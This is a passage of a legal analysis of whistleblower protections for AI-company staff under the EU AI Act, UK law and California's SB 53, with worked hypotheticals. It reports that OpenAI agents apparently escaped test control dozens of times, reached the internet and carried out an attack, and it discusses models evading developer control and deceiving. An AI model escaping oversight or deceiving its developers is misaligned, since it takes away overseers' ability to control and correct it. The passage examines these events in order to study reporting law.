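France's broad definition should cover the AI Act without any change. An independent public rights authority, the Défenseur des droits, also helps whistleblowers. Its *La protection des lanceurs d’alerte en France* (2026) describes a system that a 2022 reform considerably strengthened, and lists the authorities that can receive external reports.

Germany's whistleblower law, the *Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz*, covers breaches of the laws it lists, so the government had to add the AI Act to that list. An early draft of Germany's AI legislation did so expressly to implement Article 87, and Articles 2 to 4 of the later bill in the Bundestag adapted existing laws to the AI Act. The final act, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), was published on 28 July 2026, five days before Article 87 applied. German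 employees are therefore probably covered, but anyone about to report should check the current wording of the whistleblower law.

Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might be late in updating their laws. If a country's law has a closed list that still omits the AI Act, the employee can ask the court to interpret national law in line with EU law as far as its wording allows. They can also rely on Article 87 itself, because the AI Act is a regulation and applies directly in every EU country. The employer would argue that Article 87 only points to a directive, which imposes duties on governments but not on companies. If the employee loses, they may be able to claim compensation from the state for failing to update its law, but that would require a second lawsuit, probably years later.

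### The same report from Paris, London and San Francisco

Suppose three engineers at the same developer each use the tool in October 2026 to report that the company released a model in the EU without evaluating it for cyberattacks. One works in Paris, one in London and one in San Francisco, each under a local contract. The company identifies and dismisses all three.

| What EU law or the AI Office gives | Paris | London | San Francisco |
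|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality from the AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against retaliation | Yes, through French law | No | No |
| Immunity for breaking a confidentiality agreement | Yes, for information needed to reveal the breach | No | No |

All three have reported the same possible breach. Article 2 of the AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Office can therefore investigate the developer based on any of the reports, but its authority over the model does not cover how the company treats its staff in California.

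The engineer in Paris has a strong case. In March 2026, France's highest court for employment disputes, the Cour de cassation, held that an employer cannot punish or dismiss an employee for a report that complies with the whistleblower law, according to the lawyer Frédéric Chhum. A French court can declare the dismissal void and order the company to take the engineer back.

The company could not easily avoid this by writing Californian law into the contract. Under the EU's rules on cross-border contracts, employees keep the mandatory protections of the country where they usually work. Shares are a harder question because the American parent company may have granted them to the engineer under a separate American agreement. A French court might award compensation for losing them, but the engineer could have difficulty collecting it from the parent if the French subsidiary cannot pay.

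An engineer in London cannot rely on the EU whistleblower directive, because Britain stopped following EU law at the end of 2020, before the December 2021 deadline for members to pass their whistleblower laws. British law has its own protection for whistleblowers, but it sets stricter conditions for reports to bodies outside an official list, so the engineer should ask a lawyer whether a report to Brussels would qualify.

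An employee in San Francisco is no better protected under EU law, and Californian law may not make up for this. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections* quotes the state's general whistleblower statute, which protects employees who disclose violations of state, federal or local rules. The AI Act is not among these rules. The same skipped test may also break SB 53, but it is uncertain whether a Californian court would protect someone who reported it only to a foreign regulator. AIWI suggests that some US employees could get protection through a separate procedure at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, if the company has misled its shareholders.

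A different contract might change the answers for London and San Francisco. AIWI says the Directive's protection depends on whether EU law governs the reporter's contract, and Koivula and Koch would extend it to people who work outside the EU on an EU employment contract. The Directive contains neither rule and has no article on territory. An engineer the Paris office sends to San Francisco for six months would have a good claim to French protection, because they still usually work in France. Someone who has lived in California for five years on a French contract would have a much weaker claim. Citizenship makes no difference, so a French engineer with an ordinary Californian contract is in the same position as an American colleague.

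The engineer in San Francisco is usually safest if they also report to a Californian authority, either before using the EU tool or at the same time.

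## Reporting to California's authorities

California protects a report only if the statute covers what is reported, who reports it and who receives it. The engineer in San Francisco is easily covered if the company committed to the cyberattack test in its safety framework. Skipping the test then violated SB 53, and any employee can report such a violation to almost any government agency. Protection is much narrower for reports of conduct that is dangerous but lawful.

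### A breach of the law or a lawful danger

California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, applies in every industry. It protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that their information discloses a violation, even if they turn out to be wrong (California Legislature, *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2026).

SB 53 made this older law more useful by giving AI developers new duties. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, lists breaches that any employee can now report, including a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, an incident the company failed to report in time, and a change to the framework without a published justification. Another is leaving required information out of the transparency report that a developer must publish with each new model. A large developer's report must summarise its risk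 assessments, give their results and say how far outside evaluators took part. An employee who knows that the company left out an alarming result may have a breach to report.

SB 53 also lets some employees report a danger even if the developer has broken no law. Under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk.

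Suppose a researcher finds that a new model gives expert help with making a pathogen, and the company plans to release it with safeguards the researcher knows are weak. If the framework leaves the release decision to management, the company may not have broken any law. The researcher can still take the evidence to the Attorney General, but only if they are a "covered employee".

### Who is a covered employee

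A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". SB 53 defines a critical safety incident twice, in the Business and Professions Code to determine what developers must report to the state, and in the Labor Code to determine who is a covered employee. Both definitions list the same four kinds of incident, which involve a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and deception by a model.

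A developer has to tell Cal OES about stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, but the Labor Code version also covers thefts that lead only to property damage or loss. It also applies to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with less than 10^26 operations.

LawAI points out that the property wording could cover anyone who works on information security, because protecting the weights from intruders addresses the risk of theft. A narrower reading would cover only the safety team, or only those members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way are probably covered, but a court may have to decide.

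For an engineer who maintains the servers where a company tests its models, the answer probably depends more on assigned duties than on job title. Being on the rota to respond to security alerts would help, as would a document making the engineer responsible for keeping the test environment sealed.

The company's own paperwork may also help an employee show that they are covered. A frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, and it can do this by sending each of them a written notice every year and having them acknowledge it. An engineer who has signed such a notice has good evidence that the employer considered them covered. The lack of a notice proves little, because the company can put up a poster instead.

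Contractors have no protection under either section, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. LawAI suggests someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee. California's general test for employment would help, because it usually requires the hiring company to prove that a worker is an independent contractor, but the test has many exceptions.

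Section 1102.5 should stop an outside evaluation firm from dismissing its employees for reporting a breach. But as LawAI notes, SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers themselves, and the developer could stop hiring the firm. If the firm depends on one large client, that threat may deter its employees from reporting almost as much as the threat of dismissal would.

The new protection also applies only if the employer is a frontier developer, which can be hard to establish because companies often keep their training figures secret. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. Developers have trained much stronger models since, so that list is probably out of date. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* had earlier listed OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as the companies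 SB 53 would regulate. Staff at a smaller developer can still use section 1102.5 to report breaches of other laws.

### Who can receive the report

Under section 1107.1, a covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Section 1102.5 more broadly allows any employee to report a breach to a government or law enforcement agency, including Cal OES.

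The table assumes that the reporter is an employee or contractor of a frontier developer in California and has reasonable cause for the belief.

| Who reports what | Attorney General or federal authority | Manager or authorised colleague | Anonymous internal channel | Cal OES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee, breach of SB 53 | Protected (1102.5 and 1107.1) | Protected (1102.5 and 1107.1) | Protected (1102.5 and 1107.1) | Protected (1102.5) |
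| Covered employee, catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected (1107.1) | Protected (1107.1) | Protected (1107.1) | Not protected |
| Other employee, breach of SB 53 or another law | Protected (1102.5) | Protected (1102.5) | Probably protected (1102.5), if the company gives them access | Protected (1102.5) |
| Other employee, danger that breaks no law | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
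| Contractor, either subject | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

A covered employee should therefore report a danger that breaks no law to the Attorney General as well as Cal OES, even though Cal OES is the state's emergency agency. LawAI calls the separation between the two offices' channels unusual. Cal OES could pass the report on, but it is doubtful that this would count as the employee's own disclosure. Neither section expressly protects a disclosure to the press or the public, even if the danger is imminent.

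Tech Policy Press' *California’s new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* raises two doubts about who may receive reports. The first is whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, which should not matter in practice because section 1107.1 refers to the state Attorney General's hotline and the US Attorney General is a federal authority. The second, more serious doubt, which LawAI shares, is whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority". Because this is unclear, a covered employee reporting a danger that involves no breach of law should not report only to Congress.

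Only large frontier developers must have an internal channel. The company must update the person who made a report every month on its investigation and any action taken, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

A covered employee can use the channel in good faith, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under section 1107.1. LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who sent a report, particularly if only a few covered employees have access, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid them from trying. Employees may also want to find out who reads the reports, because an in-house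 lawyer owes a duty to the company, not to the employee, and may not be a covered employee with authority to investigate.

### The Attorney General's hotline

The Attorney General takes whistleblower reports by telephone at 1-800-952-5225, the number listed in a notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations. Section 1107.1 expressly allows covered employees to use this hotline to report both breaches and dangers. The Attorney General does not appear to offer a separate form for reports about AI, so the person who answers may not know what a frontier framework is.

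California Labor Code section 1102.7 requires the Attorney General to refer calls to "the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation". For a breach of SB 53, that should be the Attorney General's own office, because only that office can sue for the Act's penalties. So a caller should mention SB 53 in the first sentence and ask which unit will receive the report.

Where employees should report a danger that breaks no law is less clear. LawAI says that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, that Cal OES lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack may change this. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies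 partly on public nuisance law, which lets the state ask a court to stop conduct that endangers the public. If the court accepts that approach, the Attorney General could use it against some dangers that SB 53 does not prohibit.

A call to the hotline cannot by itself start a legal time limit, so an employee can call early with an incomplete account without shortening the time available for a later lawsuit.

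### The Cal OES portal

Developers and members of the public use the same online portal to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which links to the portal, describes submissions as confidential. A report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short, plain description of it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

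An employee who uses the portal counts as a member of the public. Cal OES must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so an employee's report could go unread. The report must also describe an incident that has already happened, rather than warn that one is likely. An employee can still send Cal OES evidence of a breach in some other way.

The timing of a report can affect the employee's protection. Suppose staff discover a critical safety incident on 1 March and an employee reports it to Cal OES on 4 March. The developer normally has 15 days to report, so it has not yet broken the rule, and the employee may have disclosed an incident but not a violation. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours, and an employee who reasonably believes it has missed that deadline has a stronger claim to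 protection. LawAI thinks this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have reported an incident.

An employee who does not want to wait can look for a breach that has already occurred. For example, the incident may have happened because the company never installed a safeguard that the framework promised. A covered employee can also report a continuing danger to the Attorney General on the first day.

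### Confidentiality and public records

Section 1102.7 requires the Attorney General, or the agency that receives the referral, to keep information from the hotline confidential during the initial review, including the names of the caller and the employer. LawAI is therefore wrong about the hotline when it says that the external channels "do not have any requirements for anonymity or confidentiality".

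LawAI's criticism is fair for the period after the initial review. The statute does not specify how long that review lasts or what happens to the caller's name afterwards. The duty also applies only to information received through the hotline, so a letter to the Attorney General would not be covered. Neither state route guarantees anonymity, although a caller can decline to give a name.

Confidentiality has weaker legal backing at Cal OES. SB 53 requires the agency to limit access to developers' risk summaries to staff who need to know, but sets no such rule for incident reports from the public. The agency's website promises confidentiality, which is useful, but the promise does not have the force of a statute.

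SB 53 also allows both authorities to send critical safety incident reports and covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the list does not include the reporter's identity. An employee who fears exposure may want to ask the authority in writing to remove their name and job title before sharing the report.

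Journalists, competitors and the employer cannot get these reports under the California Public Records Act, which gives people a right to see state records. SB 53 exempts reports from covered employees, critical safety incident reports to Cal OES and developers' assessments of risk from internal use. It does not mention reports that other employees make under section 1102.5, but the Public Records Act exempts complaints to the Attorney General and Cal OES, which should cover most of those reports.

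The California Legislature justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not mention protecting the people who report. The exemption does not prevent a court from ordering the state to produce a report during a lawsuit, so employees have reason to word their reports as carefully as they would in the AI Office's tool.

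### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A lawful danger is reportable only if it results from a catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must come from the way a frontier developer develops, stores, uses or deploys a model. The possible harm, to which the model must contribute materially, is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or property damage or loss of more than $1 billion. It must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

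- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. An employee worried about a lawful military use of the company's model therefore cannot rely on this ground, even if that use could kill many people. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

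The threshold for reporting is "more than 50" deaths and serious injuries combined. LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths is apparently not bad enough to report, even if the developer is ignoring it. Fifty deaths alone would not be enough either. But an accident that kills 49 people will usually injure others, and those with serious injuries would count towards the total.

Forecasts are also never this exact. If a researcher's best estimate is 49 deaths, the same analysis might give a 40% chance of more than 50, which a court could easily consider a material risk. The researcher should therefore report the range as well as the central estimate. LawAI's broader worry is harder to answer, because employees have to make this calculation before they know whether the law protects them, and some will decide not to report.

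Harm spread over many incidents can exceed the threshold in total without any single incident reaching it. Suppose a model gives expert help to poisoners, and a researcher expects 200 separate poisonings over a year, each with one victim. The total is four times the threshold. LawAI gives a similar example, in which one model threatens hundreds of people through separate channels at different times.

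SB 53 does not define "incident", so it is sometimes arguable whether several events count as one. If agents use the same flaw to attack 40 hospitals in one weekend, an employee could reasonably call that a single incident, and the Act requires courts to interpret it liberally. The report should stress what the attacks have in common, such as the model, the flaw and the timing.

The cyberattack clause covers only conduct with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang uses a model to shut down a power grid, and its members choose the targets and approve each step, the danger is not reportable under that clause, even if the attack could kill thousands. It is unclear whether the clause applies if a person picks the target and then leaves an AI agent to work alone for three days. The weapons clause has no such limit, so the definition covers a terrorist who directs a model in making a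 nerve agent.

A large property loss may not meet section 1107.1's requirements, which include a danger to public health or safety as well as a catastrophic risk. A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of financial records without hurting anyone would be a catastrophic risk, but an employee would also have to explain how the loss could hurt people, for instance by stopping hospitals from paying for medicines.

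When a danger fails one of these tests, the company's framework may still provide grounds for a report. If the company promised in its framework to test for misuse by criminals and did not, it has breached SB 53. Any employee can report that breach without predicting how many people would die.

### Would the law have protected a warning about OpenAI's agents?

Cal OES has defended its view that the Hugging Face attack was below the threshold for a mandatory report. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The attack did not cause harm on the scale the Act requires, so the only remaining ground for a mandatory report was deception, which is disputed.

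A model can escape its developer's control many times without the developer having to report it, because loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI also asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards".

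Whether an employee could have warned about the attack doesn't depend on whether the company had to report it. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had called the hotline in late May, when an internal team had already seen test agents reach the internet. The agents had evaded their developer's control and were acting without supervision, and they had strong hacking skills, so the danger was of a type the law covers. The difficulty is its scale, because the engineer would have needed reasonable cause to believe in May that there was a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion-dollar loss that also endangered public safety.

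An engineer who knew how capable the models were might have made that case by describing what they could do to a hospital network or a power company. The belief could still have been reasonable even though the later attack hurt nobody. But an engineer who reported only that agents were leaving messages on an internal server and downloading files would probably have failed. Someone outside the covered group would have had no protection on this ground.

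The engineer would have done better to report a breach. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies. The Attorney General sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. An engineer who reported in May that the company's public assurances were false would have disclosed a possible violation of that law, and perhaps of SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

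Section 1102.5 would then have protected the engineer whether or not they were a covered employee. Even if OpenAI wins the case, the engineer's belief could still have been reasonable, and it would be hard to call it unreasonable when the state's attorney general later made much the same allegation in court. However, the engineer would have needed to know what the company was telling the public, which many people who maintain servers do not follow closely.

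### How the bill narrowed

Earlier versions of SB 53 would have protected more people. A California Assembly committee's analysis of one version describes protections for large developers' employees and contractors who report risks or breaches. Under that version, the Attorney General would also have run the incident reporting system, so company reports and employees' tips would have gone to the same office.

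According to San Francisco Public Press, the bill was strongest when it reached the Assembly's appropriations committee in July 2025. It left the committee on 29 August with an amendment that weakened it, and legislators made dozens more changes by 5 September. The table shows the changes that matter most to someone deciding whether to report.

| Subject | Earlier version | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
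| Workers with whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only, and only covered employees for lawful dangers |
| Theft or alteration of weights | Reportable if it could lead to safety risks | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
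| Revenue of a "large" developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |

A later California Assembly analysis says legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It lists the loss of audits, the higher revenue threshold and the removal of the Attorney General's power to adjust the law by regulation, but does not explain why contractors lost their protection. According to San Francisco Public Press, the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked the staff of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, who had made each edit, a spokesperson replied that they could not answer.

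The lower casualty threshold broadened the law by letting covered employees report smaller disasters. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had questioned the original figure of 100 at a committee hearing. Wiener's spokesperson said of the choice of threshold, "We had to pick a number."

The change on stolen weights weakened the reporting system more. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, explained that a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. The developer need not report the theft as an incident until it causes harm, which may be months later. A security engineer who knows of the theft may be the state's only early source, and the Labor Code's mention of property makes it more likely that this engineer is a covered employee. But to be protected, the engineer must still show either a catastrophic danger or a breach, such as a failure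 to follow the security measures in the framework.

### The argument over who can report a danger

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. LawAI is less harsh and regards the protection for reporting breaches of SB 53 as a major success. It mainly criticizes the protection for reporting dangers that break no law, because it is unclear which employees are covered and the threshold is high.

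The best argument for the limit, which LawAI acknowledges, is that people responsible for managing these risks are usually best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. Whether a company ran a promised test is fairly easy to check, but a claim that a model could cause mass deaths is much harder, and a state office with few AI specialists could waste months on speculation from people who had seen only part of the evidence. Reports of such dangers may also contain details of how to build a weapon, which is a reason for fewer people to send them.

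The law already requires reasonable cause, which weakens this argument. A designer who has only heard a rumour would fail that test, but one who has read the evaluation results might pass. Limiting the ground to certain jobs mainly excludes people who have good evidence but whose duties don't qualify. It also relies heavily on the safety team to report, though its members may have approved the decision that someone else wants to question.

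The agents at OpenAI left their traces on an ordinary software server, where the first person to notice could easily have no formal responsibility for catastrophic risk. If that person sees no breach of law, their best option may be to take the evidence to a covered colleague, who can report it with protection, although the person who found it would still have none.

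## What protects a reporter in California

California relies mainly on employees to enforce its ban on retaliation by suing the company. They can also complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, normally within a year. The rules for covered employees are in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces in full. Other employees use section 1102.5 and nearby sections, which have much the same rules of proof.

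Suppose the engineer in San Francisco is a covered employee and tells the Attorney General on 20 March that the company skipped the cyberattack test it had promised. In April the Attorney General's office asks the company for its evaluation records. On 15 May the company dismisses the engineer for downloading confidential files.

### What each side must prove

The engineer first has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the report qualified for protection and was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. A contributing factor need not be the main reason. It is enough to prove that managers were already unhappy about the downloads and that the state's request for records led them to act.

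Dates and managers' messages can help, but the engineer also has to show that someone involved in the decision knew about the report. Anonymity can therefore weaken a later lawsuit in California, as it can in Europe. Section 1102.5 reduces the problem because it also protects employees whose employer believes they have reported a breach or may do so. Section 1107.1 has no such wording, so someone the company wrongly suspects of reporting a danger that breaks no law may have no claim.

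The timing also helps the engineer, who was dismissed 56 days after the report. Under section 98.6 of the Labor Code, a court presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts, including a report under section 1102.5. The employer can rebut this presumption. The presumption also does not expressly cover reports under section 1107.1 about dangers that break no law.

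The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer for "legitimate, independent reasons" even without the report. This means the jury must find it highly probable. If the jury finds it only probable that the company would have dismissed the engineer over the downloads anyway, the company loses. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court considered almost identical wording in section 1102.6 and held that employees do not also have to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext.

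To meet that standard, the company would want to produce a written policy on downloads, the access logs, and examples of other people it had fired for the same thing. The engineer would look for colleagues who downloaded just as much and kept their jobs.

The case is harder if the engineer copied the files to report the missing test. The company would call the copying separate misconduct, while the engineer would argue that it was part of the report and so not an "independent" reason. Section 1107.1 does not resolve this, and it has no equivalent of the Whistleblower Directive's immunity for people who acquire documents lawfully. Telling the Attorney General which records exist is therefore safer than taking copies.

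The Directive presumes retaliation, so employees in the EU have less to prove at first than employees in California, but it does not specify as demanding a standard of proof for the employer's rebuttal as California does.

### Orders before trial

A covered employee can ask a superior court for a temporary order before trial or during an administrative case. The court must grant "appropriate" relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. This standard is easier to meet than the usual one for preliminary injunctions in California, under which courts weigh the applicant's chance of winning and the harm to each side.

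The judge still has some discretion, because the section also refers to relief that is "just and proper". To decide what is just, the court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. If colleagues have stopped raising concerns since the dismissal and are willing to sign statements saying so, those statements could help the engineer.

The section does not list the orders a court can make. A judge could plausibly order the company to reinstate the engineer, keep paying their salary, or stop enforcing a confidentiality clause. The company might object to restoring the engineer's access to its unreleased models, and a judge might accept paid leave as a compromise.

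The company cannot suspend the order by appealing, although litigants in California often can suspend orders that way. However, the order cannot stop the company from disciplining or dismissing the employee for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim. In the engineer's case, the two sides would therefore argue about the downloads at this stage as well as at trial.

Many US employment contracts require private arbitration of disputes, and federal law generally makes these clauses enforceable. An arbitrator may therefore decide the engineer's claim out of public view, although California courts can grant some temporary relief while the arbitration is pending.

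### Whether the employee can win damages

Section 1107.1 mentions only injunctions and legal fees for a whistleblower who sues for retaliation. LawAI says the whistleblower would be entitled to damages as well as an injunction, but whether that is right depends on what the employee reported.

An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 can seek damages. Section 1102.5 also covers such a report, and section 1105 preserves an employee's right to recover damages for violations of the chapter that contains both sections. Section 1107.1 leaves those rights intact and makes its own remedies "cumulative", so a covered employee can claim under both section 1107.1 and section 1102.5. The San Francisco engineer reported a breach and could therefore seek compensation for lost pay and other losses, probably including the shares that the company cancelled.

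A covered employee who reported a danger that broke no law has a weaker claim to damages, because section 1102.5 does not apply and section 1105 is in a different chapter from SB 53's provisions. The employee could argue that the Legislature must have intended damages, since SB 53 refers to a "civil action" and a "successful action" and adds its remedies to those in other laws. The company would reply that the Legislature specified fees and injunctions, and would have mentioned damages if it had wanted them. No court appears to have decided the question.

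A dismissed employee can also sue under *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), which allows damages when a dismissal violates a fundamental public policy. Section 1107.1 is good evidence of such a policy. The employee can recover damages for emotional distress and, if the employer acted with malice or oppression, punitive damages. An employee who was only demoted can't bring a *Tameny* claim and would have to rely on the argument about section 1107.1.

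| What the employee can get | After reporting a breach of SB 53 | After reporting a lawful danger (covered employees only) |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary order before trial | Yes | Yes |
| Legal fees, if the employee wins | Yes, if the court agrees | Yes, if the court agrees |
| Damages for dismissal | Yes | Probably, through a *Tameny* claim |
| Damages for demotion or a lost promotion | Yes | Arguable |
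| Civil penalty of up to $10,000 | Yes | Not under section 1107.1 |

Section 1107.1 does not entitle the company to its legal fees if the employee loses. Without the risk of owing those fees, an employee should find it easier to hire a lawyer who will take the case for a share of any money recovered.

LawAI also criticises SB 53 for leaving out whistleblowers' relatives, since spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI. Section 1107.1 has no rule about relatives. Section 1102.5 protects a relative who works for the same employer if the whistleblower reported a breach, but it does not protect a spouse at another AI company.

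### The penalties for retaliation and for other breaches

Under section 1102.5, an employer can face a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, paid to the employee. SB 53 did not raise that amount. The maximum for a large frontier developer's other breaches, such as failing to follow its framework, is $1 million per violation.

A company that skips a promised test and then fires the person who reports it could therefore pay a penalty 100 times as large for skipping the test as for the firing. Even a company just at the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer earns $10,000 in less than 11 minutes and $1 million in about 17 and a half hours.

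LawAI doubts that such a small penalty would deter a large developer, but thinks a lawsuit by the employee could. Damages would often be much more than $10,000, especially for someone who lost shares. A lawsuit also lets the employee's lawyers demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which a company may fear more than the cost. But the employee must be willing to sue a former employer in an industry with few large employers. Proposed federal bills would add remedies.

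### Contracts and notices

Section 1107.1 bans frontier developers from making, adopting or enforcing any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. Because the ban includes enforcement, it should also apply to agreements staff signed before 2026. A second ban covers new contracts that would prevent a covered employee from reporting under section 1102.5, for example to Cal OES.

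For other employees, section 1102.5 prohibits rules and policies that prevent such reports but does not mention contracts. A company would still struggle to enforce a contract with the same effect as a banned policy.

The section does not define "prevents". A severance agreement that pays an employee only if they promise not to contact the Attorney General would clearly break the rule. It is less clear whether a general confidentiality clause that doesn't mention regulators breaks it, though an employee may well assume that the clause forbids every report. A requirement to tell the legal department before calling the hotline may also break it, because the employee would lose their anonymity.

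The ban would apply to an exit agreement like those OpenAI used until 2024 if the agreement stopped a covered employee from reporting to the Attorney General. The ban would not stop the company from asking the same person never to criticise it in public. People who sign after leaving may have to argue that they still count as employees.

Reports often contain trade secrets, and section 1107.1 gives no express immunity for disclosing them. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A report about a skipped test should meet that condition, but a report about a danger that breaks no law may not.

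Under SB 53, a frontier developer can inform covered employees of their rights by putting up a poster or by sending them a written notice every year. If it uses a poster, it must also give new covered employees an equivalent notice and periodically send one to those who work remotely. SB 53 sets no specific fine for failing to notify staff, but section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the failure to a government agency.

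### Using the internal channel

The law requires a large developer to send monthly updates to anyone who has used its anonymous channel, but it sets few standards for those updates and no deadline for finishing the investigation. A company could write "the investigation is continuing" every month for a year. Someone who receives several updates like that has good reason to go to the Attorney General, and copies of them would help show that the company knew about the problem if it later denies it.

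The quarterly reports give directors a chance to notice a problem that managers have ignored. However, the section does not forbid the company from showing a report to the officer or director accused in it, so an employee who accuses a senior executive cannot be sure that the executive won't see the report.

LawAI criticises the mismatch between the standard for using the channel, good faith, and the standard for protection, reasonable cause. Good faith requires only honesty, while reasonable cause also requires facts that would lead a sensible person to the same conclusion.

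Suppose a researcher hears at lunch that a new model failed a biological weapons test, honestly believes it, and reports it anonymously without seeing any results. The company works out who wrote the report and dismisses the researcher. The researcher was entitled to use the channel, but a court might decide that a rumor heard at lunch was not reasonable cause. The claim would be much stronger if the researcher had read a summary of the results, even if the summary later turned out to be wrong.

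LawAI overstates the protection when it says elsewhere that SB 53 "clearly prohibits retaliation" against people qualified to use the channel, as its own example of the mismatch shows. The lower standard for using the channel is sensible, since companies should want to hear early worries that staff cannot yet support. But the Legislature could have protected everyone who uses the channel in good faith and kept the stricter standard for reports to the state.

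Until it does, an employee should explain in the report what they saw, when they saw it and why it worried them. A dated private note of the same facts, without confidential files, may help show later that their belief was reasonable.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and program manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was its technical contact for METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

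OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give the specific reasons. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The company told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

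The three dispute this. On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, denying that they had leaked concerns to *The Information*, a technology news site, about how well the company could monitor its Astra model. They wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs", as quoted in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch (2026) and two other supporters of whistleblowers. They also warned that the dismissals were making current staff afraid to speak.

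Each of them describes a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was because of the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni says the company told him that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
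- Wang says the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she says she had asked its IT staff to remove it. Koch adds her account that she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

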